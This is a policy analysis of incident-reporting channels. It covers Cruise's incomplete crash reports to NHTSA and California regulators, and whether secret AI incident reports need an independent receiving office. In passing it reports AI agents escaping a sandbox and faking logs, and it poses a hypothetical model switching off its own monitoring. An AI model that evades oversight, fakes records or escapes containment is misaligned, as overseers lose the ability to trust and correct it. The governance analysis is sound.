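Under the 2025 amendment, a company usually no longer has to tell NHTSA when another driver bumps into its stationary driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA says such minor collisions seldom help its investigations. But they belong to the most common type of crash that Alam and colleagues found, and a pattern of them might reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. In *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the California DMV tells manufacturers to align their collision reports with the federal order, so these crashes may no longer appear in the state's records either.

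Published crash reports also don't show how often a company's cars crash per mile. Companies reported 927 crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports because it doesn't intend them for comparing companies. In 2026, California began requiring mileage from all permit holders, including those running commercial services.

The state's older rule had a larger gap because it required crash reports only for cars on testing permits. A company could carry paying passengers under a deployment permit without having to report crashes to the DMV. A 2024 bill, AB 3061, would have covered both types of permit, according to LegiPlex, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, Hawkins reported in *California governor signs veto autonomous vehicle law*. The DMV closed the gap with its own regulations, which took effect on 28 April 2026.

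### What Cruise told each office

Just before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with officials. According to Luu's notes on the firm's report, an engineer wrote in an internal chat at 3:45 a.m. that the car had driven on after the collision, apparently with the pedestrian beneath it. Cruise said that more than 100 employees knew about this before the first meetings with officials that day.

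Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and let officials ask questions. Its employees never raised the dragging themselves.

| Office | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The part of the video showing the dragging didn't play. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon, then filed a written report that omitted the dragging. | The 10-day report also omitted it. The 30-day report, on 2 November, described it. |
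| DMV and highway patrol | Cruise said it had played the full video over a poor connection. The DMV said it had seen only part. | Cruise sent the full video on 13 October, after the DMV asked for it. |
| Public Utilities Commission, which also permits driverless taxi services | Cruise telephoned. The commission later said Cruise had withheld the dragging; Cruise employees said it had declined the video. | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October. |
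| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video played several times. Officials saw the dragging and asked about it. | These officials already knew. |

The omissions in the written reports are harder to excuse than a bad internet connection. The form for the first federal report required an account of what happened after the crash. A paralegal filed the 10-day report without mentioning the dragging because nobody had told them to include it.

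Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its duties (Fortune, 2024). The firm concluded, without interviewing any of the officials, that Cruise had meant to show everyone the full video. Smith (2024), a law scholar, also points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report left out General Motors' internal discussions.

### How the omission came out

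On 6 October, Forbes reported that the taxi had dragged the woman 20 feet, citing a local politician. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for a more complete video. On 12 October, NHTSA told Cruise it intended to open an investigation, and on 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

The published crash reports did not help reveal the dragging. Cruise's first two federal reports left it out. As of January 2026, the DMV's public list had Cruise reports for crashes on 27 September and 6 October 2023 but none for 2 October. The taxi was probably running under Cruise's deployment permit, which did not require a report.

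The omission became public because several offices could see the evidence themselves and someone outside Cruise talked to a reporter. NHTSA had the full video within a day of the crash, so its staff could also have discovered that the written report was incomplete. It is unclear whether they did before Forbes published its article.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the agency's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms.

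Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more than the $2 million in fines did. Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service.

Under the amended federal order, Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October, a day after the Forbes article. The order now requires an update only when a company receives materially new or different information. Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed its first report, so it might have argued that it did not have to file an update. But the order also directs companies to contact NHTSA promptly when they find an error in a report.

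### Whether publication made independence matter less

NHTSA is part of the US Department of Transportation, under the president, and the DMV is part of the governor's administration. Both punish the companies that report to them. NHTSA's safety work is now also part of a federal policy to help the industry grow. Mayer Brown (2025) describes the agency as ready to look for more ways to speed up the development of automated vehicles. Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed the 2025 amendment, said that it and another change would help manufacturers "develop faster", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

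Publication makes it harder for such an office to ignore what it receives. If NHTSA overlooked a series of similar crashes by one company's cars, a researcher could find them in the data and ask why. Nobody outside government can do this with reports under SB 53, because they are secret.

But NHTSA still decides what companies must report, and outsiders can't analyse crashes that are missing from the data. Because the reports were published, outsiders could judge the 2025 changes with some knowledge of what data they would lose. NHTSA responded publicly to their comments but did not change the order.

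The government's control over the order also makes the open channel less secure. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal it. NHTSA kept the order and later refused a request to stop collecting Level 2 reports, which suggests that its policy of helping manufacturers has limits. But the reporting duty ends in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it. NHTSA also needs approval to collect the reports from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, and in May 2026 it asked for another three years of approval.

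NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which a later administration would find harder to withdraw. California's April 2026 regulations require companies to keep sending crash reports to the DMV in the federal format even if the federal requirement ends. But NHTSA says its policy aims to replace "an onerous patchwork of State laws", so it could try to replace California's reporting requirement too.

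### What SB 1246 adds

Crash reports leave out driverless cars that block a road without hitting anything, which firefighters and police complain about. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Before its 2026 regulations, California's DMV learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. The regulations require companies to report when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

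Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2028, manufacturers must give the DMV quarterly records of crashes, stranded cars, obstructions, fleet-wide failures, and how quickly their technicians reached the scene. The DMV must publish quarterly statistics that name each manufacturer, whereas Cal OES must anonymise its annual summary of AI incidents.

The statistics will be less informative than individual reports. They might show that a company's cars caused 40 obstructions in three months, but not how one obstruction delayed an ambulance. The Legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no exemption like SB 53's from public records requests. A journalist may therefore be able to request the underlying records, although other exemptions could apply.

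SB 1246 also gives more offices a reason to check a company's account of an incident. During a fleet-wide failure, the manufacturer must immediately tell affected local governments where its cars are and what condition they are in. City attorneys and county counsel, who don't work for the governor, can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The DMV may share its records with the Public Utilities Commission, which didn't receive Cruise's full video of the 2023 crash until 17 days after it happened.

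## What the receiving office's independence changes, and what it does not

Political leaders choose the heads of most of the offices below, and only three of the ten channels publish individual reports.

| Channel | Receiving office | Who controls it | Whether it also punishes or promotes | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | Governor | Neither | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
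| New York, RAISE Act | DIGIT, in the financial regulator | Governor, with Senate confirmation of the superintendent | Attorney general sues | Reports exempt; annual summary to state leaders from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency agency and attorney general | Governor (agency); voters (attorney general) | Attorney general punishes | Redacted audits from 2028, annual summary by 2029 |
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | Varies; Italy's prime minister can dismiss the head of its authority | Punish; Italy's also promotes AI in cybersecurity | Warnings an authority chooses to publish; some documents on request |
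| EU, largest models | AI Office | European Commission | Both | Some documents on request |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | President | Both | No provision for publication |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Communist Party leadership | Punishes | No provision for publication |
| US aviation, near misses | NASA | President | Doesn't punish pilots | Many individual reports, without names |
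| US automated cars | NHTSA | President | Both | Individual reports with the company's name, partly redacted |
| California automated cars | DMV | Governor | Punishes | Individual reports with the company's name |

### The argument from secrecy to independence

The claim that a closed channel is worth only as much as its recipient is independent rests on this argument:

1. If the public cannot obtain a report, only the receiving office can act on it or reveal it.
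2. An office that answers to someone whom the report would embarrass has a reason to do neither.
3. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office dealt with the report or ignored it.
4. In an open channel, outsiders could read the report and complain, which would give the office a reason to act.
5. In a closed channel, therefore, the office's independence has to do the work that publicity does in an open one.

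Banking provides some evidence that offices with different loyalties treat the same confidential facts differently. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule that the law sets in advance, and their ratings are confidential. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

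State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and their leniency was associated with more bank failures. This resembles the worry about a governor and a large local employer. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because differences in resources explained part of the gap. It also found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks later.

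Only the receiving office can reveal a report, but other people often know about the incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, outside researchers found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, and San Francisco officials saw the full video of the Cruise crash. The office's control over reports matters most for incidents that stay inside a company and have no outside victim. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its losses of control.

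The argument's conclusion is its weakest step. An independent office has less reason to bury a report, but independence gives it neither a reason nor the ability to act on one. It might have too few staff, misjudge the danger, or lack the power to question the company. A published report reaches people with their own reasons to act, such as a competitor with the same fault in its model or a lawyer for someone the system injured. A second recipient or an outside auditor can also make a report harder to bury. Independence can therefore replace some of what publicity does, as these arrangements can, but it probably can't replace all of it.

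### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a model at an AI company switches off part of its own monitoring for two hours, and the law clearly requires the company to report this. The report is useful only if the company files it and someone then uses it to make a repeat less likely, for example by warning other developers. The value of the reporting channel is the chance that the company files the report multiplied by the chance that someone then uses it this way.

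| Channel | Chance the company files | Chance someone acts on a filed report | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, independent office | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Open | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Closed, dependent office | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The open channel loses reports because companies fear publicity, but more people can act on those that arrive. A closed channel does better than the open one only if 0.8 times the chance of action is greater than 0.40, so that chance must exceed 0.5. With these numbers, secrecy is worthwhile only if the receiving office is independent.

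The result depends heavily on how much publicity deters companies. If companies filed 70% of the time in the open channel instead of 50%, the channel's value would rise to 0.56, higher than that of either closed channel. The independent office has a higher value than the open channel only if the open channel's filing rate is below 60%. Nobody knows how much publicity would reduce filing by AI companies.

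The company doesn't have to report an event that falls below the reporting threshold. Unless it volunteers a report, the first number is zero, and so is the value of all three channels.

The same arithmetic can compare making the office independent with widening the law. Suppose 100 worrying events happen in a year and the law covers 20 of them. The dependent office would act on about 5, and the independent office on about 10. If legislators instead kept the dependent office and widened the law to cover 60 events, the office would act on about 14. That advantage would disappear if the extra work cut the office's chance of acting on each report from 0.3 to 0.2.

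The example leaves out some things that matter. It treats a vague report as equal to a candid one and ignores the chance that a published report helps an attacker. It also assumes that publicity doesn't affect how many incidents happen, an assumption that some research contradicts.

### How much publication changes what companies do

From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared violations near workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson calculated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement.

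A federal rule required drinking water suppliers to report violations to their customers, and larger suppliers had to mail the reports to customers' homes. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied Massachusetts suppliers between 1990 and 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*. They found that the rule reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

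A well-known result about restaurant hygiene grades has held up less well. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Ho later worked with Gailmard and colleagues on their proposal for AI incident reporting.

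These studies concern violations and inspection results, which an inspector or a laboratory usually establishes. A company writes its own incident report and can leave out the worst part, as Cruise did, so publishing these reports could have a smaller effect. The studies still suggest that publication can change companies' behaviour even when no official responds to a particular report.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) directly tested the effect of independence from the reporting company. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The experiment covered 473 factories. For one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory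 met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the repeat measurements may explain much of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason to worry about Illinois's law, under which AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors.

### Publishing part of a report, or publishing it later

A supporter of open channels can accept every reason for secrecy and still object to withholding whole reports. An office could remove the passages that would help an attacker, or delay publication for six months while companies repair the fault. NHTSA already lets companies mark confidential passages and publishes the rest.

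Publication is also common elsewhere. The public can get data from most of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare. The Food and Drug Administration publishes data from the side-effect reports that drug manufacturers must send it, even though it also regulates those manufacturers. California's Department of Justice, headed by the attorney general, runs a public system for data breaches. Companies must report to it and get no liability protection for doing so.

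So California already publishes companies' accounts of their own security failures, through the office that legislators removed from SB 53's reporting channel. Data breaches are only partly comparable to AI incidents, because a company that loses customers' data must usually tell those customers anyway and would gain little from a secret report. An AI company whose agent escaped a sandbox might have no one outside the company to notify.

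Partial publication still requires an independent office, because somebody has to decide which passages to cut. An office that wanted to protect a company or a governor could cut embarrassing passages and cite security. A legislature could require the office to justify each cut to someone outside it. A fixed publication date would also reduce the office's discretion, but it would be hard to defend for a model weakness that nobody knows how to repair.

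Someone also has to respond to what the office publishes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that several civil society groups already accept reports of many kinds of AI incident, but no mechanism commits a government or a company to respond to those reports. In the invented example, the open channel's 0.8 chance of action holds only if its reports have interested and capable readers. The Hugging Face attack had plenty, but the fortieth report of a minor escape might have few.

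### Leaving the reports with an elected executive

One argument against an independent receiving office is that it adds delay and is accountable to nobody. An emergency may not leave time for a board to meet. A governor's office can call the police, a hospital network and a power company the same night, and voters can remove the governor if the response fails.

An office under the president can use good information to prevent harm. One example is the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. In a pilot programme that began in 2022, CISA warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and Gailmard and colleagues report that this led to the mitigation of over 3 million vulnerabilities. This work takes staff, technical knowledge and contacts, none of which depends on independence from the president.

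*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for India. It recommends sending reports of AI incidents in telecoms to an existing body with technical expertise and regulatory authority, such as the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, because a new body would fragment oversight. The chosen body would keep an anonymised collection of incidents and could penalise companies that broke the reporting rules. The proposal trades independence from the authority that imposes penalties for expertise and a single point of contact.

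The argument from speed is good for urgent incidents but weaker for ordinary reports, which California gives companies 15 days to file. SB 53 also requires companies to send urgent notices to whichever authority can deal with the danger, so choosing Cal OES to receive the later report does little to speed up the first response.

A more basic problem with the argument from voters is that they can't judge how a governor handled reports they know nothing about. Californians elected Gavin Newsom's successor in November 2026, before Cal OES had published any summary of the incidents it reviewed. They could judge Newsom's response to the Hugging Face attack because the companies involved and outside investigators had published details of the attack.

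Voters also elect some officials who don't answer to the governor, such as California's attorney general. A legislature that wants reports to go to an accountable politician could therefore choose the attorney general instead of the governor's administration. It would have to accept that the attorney general can sue the company and may want to be seen doing so.

### Sending each report to several offices

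If every office has some weakness, a legislature could send each report to two of them, as Illinois will. Suppose two dependent offices each have a 0.3 chance of acting on a report, and their decisions are unrelated. The chance that both fail to act is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, so the chance that at least one acts is 0.51. This is just above the 0.5 that a closed channel needed in the invented example, so the two offices together could do slightly better than an open channel, although neither would alone.

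That calculation fails if both offices answer to the same governor, because whatever discouraged one would probably discourage the other. It also fails if each office assumes the other is handling the case. Illinois avoids the first problem because voters elect its attorney general separately, and it reduces the second by making both offices review every report.

Several sources can also give a fuller account of the same incident. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that other people had also reported. After the Cruise crash, officials who had seen different parts of the evidence could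 likewise have compared what they had seen.

Separate receiving offices would need some arrangement for combining their reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the 20 jurisdictions required anyone to combine reports from different AI providers. Eight had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Suppose three companies' models each give a few patients the same wrong advice about a drug. If each company reports to a different office, each office sees a few mistakes that look unrelated, and nobody sees that the models share a fault.

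Gailmard and colleagues would keep reports in existing specialist systems where possible and add cross-references for incidents that concern other agencies. The medical device regulator, for example, would receive reports about medical AI. Wei and Heim suggest dividing the work by purpose. One system could collect voluntary reports for developers to learn from, and another could let citizens report harms that might justify an audit. An engineer could then share a near miss without reporting it to the office that issues fines. But a company's compulsory report about a serious incident serves both purposes, so someone would still have to decide which office receives it first.

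More copies also give thieves more places to steal details of an AI company's weaknesses. For most incidents, the second office could receive a version without those details and request them if needed.

### Independence, expertise, powers and thresholds

Many of the failures in the cases had little to do with the recipient's independence.

| Failure | Would a more independent office have prevented it? | What probably would have |
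|---|---|---|
| Pilots distrusted the Federal Aviation Administration's 1975 reporting programme | Yes | A recipient that couldn't punish them |
| OpenAI apparently didn't have to tell California about the Hugging Face attack | No | A lower reporting threshold |
| Cal OES couldn't require OpenAI to explain how its agents escaped | No | Power to demand information |
| Cal OES did not publicly revisit whether the attack involved reportable deception after evidence emerged that agents had faked logs | Possibly | AI expertise and a duty to explain its decisions |
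| Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its written reports | No | Prompt comparison of the reports with the video |
| Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had reported the German wiki incident to the AI Office | Not by itself | A published list of reports |

The aviation case supports independence most clearly, but only independence from the authority that punishes people, since NASA was still under the president. The claim about closed channels is usually about independence from political leaders, and the AI cases offer much less evidence for that. Nobody has shown that Cal OES or the AI Office suppressed a report to protect a politician, but a closed channel would make suppression hard to discover, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

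The power to investigate made the most visible difference in 2026. Before SB 53 took effect, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offered no systematic way to check whether companies complied, so enforcement would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 more favourably, as part of an approach that trusts companies to manage risks and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

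For incident reports, ARI's description fits the events better. The public learned of the summer's incidents from the AI companies, Hugging Face, outside researchers and journalists. The attorney general learned of dozens more while investigating under other laws. Cal OES had no power to check OpenAI's account, and an independent Cal OES with the same powers would have had to wait for the same disclosures and news stories.

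An office can be free of political control and still lack the expertise to understand the reports it receives. A report might state that a model "behaved inconsistently under observation", and a reader who didn't know how developers monitor models could miss that the model had deceived its developers. Funding affects expertise more than legal independence does. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, while Anthropic received a $4 billion investment from Amazon. When a presidential order required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, many gave the title to officials who already had major responsibilities.

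A specialist office could have both expertise and some independence from prosecutors. According to Legiplex, an early version of California's SB 1047 would have sent incident reports to a new Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology and had the attorney general seek penalties. Amendments described in a California Assembly analysis would have placed the division under a Board of Frontier Models. A body that worked only on advanced AI would have had more reason than a disaster agency to hire people who understood the technology.

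*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that AI incidents be reported to an independent external body, which could be a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body. It also suggests that a safety board could look for the root causes of significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. The board would add investigative skill, but it could investigate only the incidents it knew about.

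A low threshold makes the other three qualities more important, because the office receives more reports and has to choose among them. It also makes the office easier to distract. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could flood a reporting system with false incidents to draw regulators away from real ones, and that AI agents will get better at writing convincing fakes. Reports from the public are harder to authenticate than compulsory reports from a few known companies, but they are the most likely to reveal an incident that a company has decided not to report.

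Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow list of severe incidents and review it regularly, either by giving an agency power to change the rules or by giving the rules an expiry date. California has already amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could change in the same way, but the office that proposes the changes would be influencing its own workload.

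### Partial remedies for a closed channel

A legislature that wants to keep incident reports secret could still make the receiving office harder to influence and easier to check.

The most direct change would be a fixed term for the head of the office, with dismissal only for serious misconduct. If the term ran past the next election, a governor who disliked a decision would usually have to wait to replace the head. But this would protect only the head, and the EU Court found in the Austrian case that an office can also lack independence because of where its staff work and who supervises them. Legal protection can also fail in practice, as when President Trump dismissed a member of the transportation safety board before his term ended.

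Mandatory forwarding would address a different danger, that the office keeps a report to itself. Under SB 53, Cal OES "may transmit" reports to the Legislature, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Changing "may" to "must", with a deadline of perhaps 30 days, would give a small bipartisan committee a chance to notice an ignored report. Its members would need secure access and someone to explain the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that state legislatures mostly lack dedicated technical advisers. Politicians may also leak a report that embarrasses their opponents, which would make companies more guarded.

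The office could easily publish, every three months, how many reports it had received in each legal category and how many it had closed, passed on or left open. With these counts, it could have answered the California legislator who said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Publishing the dates of reports would also help, as the confusion over the German wiki showed. Even a date could sometimes identify a company, but hiding the fact that a company obeyed the law gives it only limited protection.

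Counts can't show whether the office handled its reports well, so someone outside the office has to read the reports to judge that. An inspector general, an official who investigates a government body from within and reports to both its head and legislators, could do this without making the reports public. Inspectors general also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

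California's State Auditor is independent of the governor's administration and can examine state agencies' confidential records, so the state may not need a new official to check how the office handles incident reports. Once a year, the auditor could sample the reports and check how long each one waited, whether someone qualified read it, whether the office warned anyone and what happened next. The published findings could leave out the companies' names and all technical details. NASA did something similar in 1976, when it published what had become of its first aviation alerts.

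An audit of Cal OES's files would still miss every incident that a company decided not to report. To find those, the auditor would also need the companies' internal incident logs, which Illinois's private auditors may be able to request.
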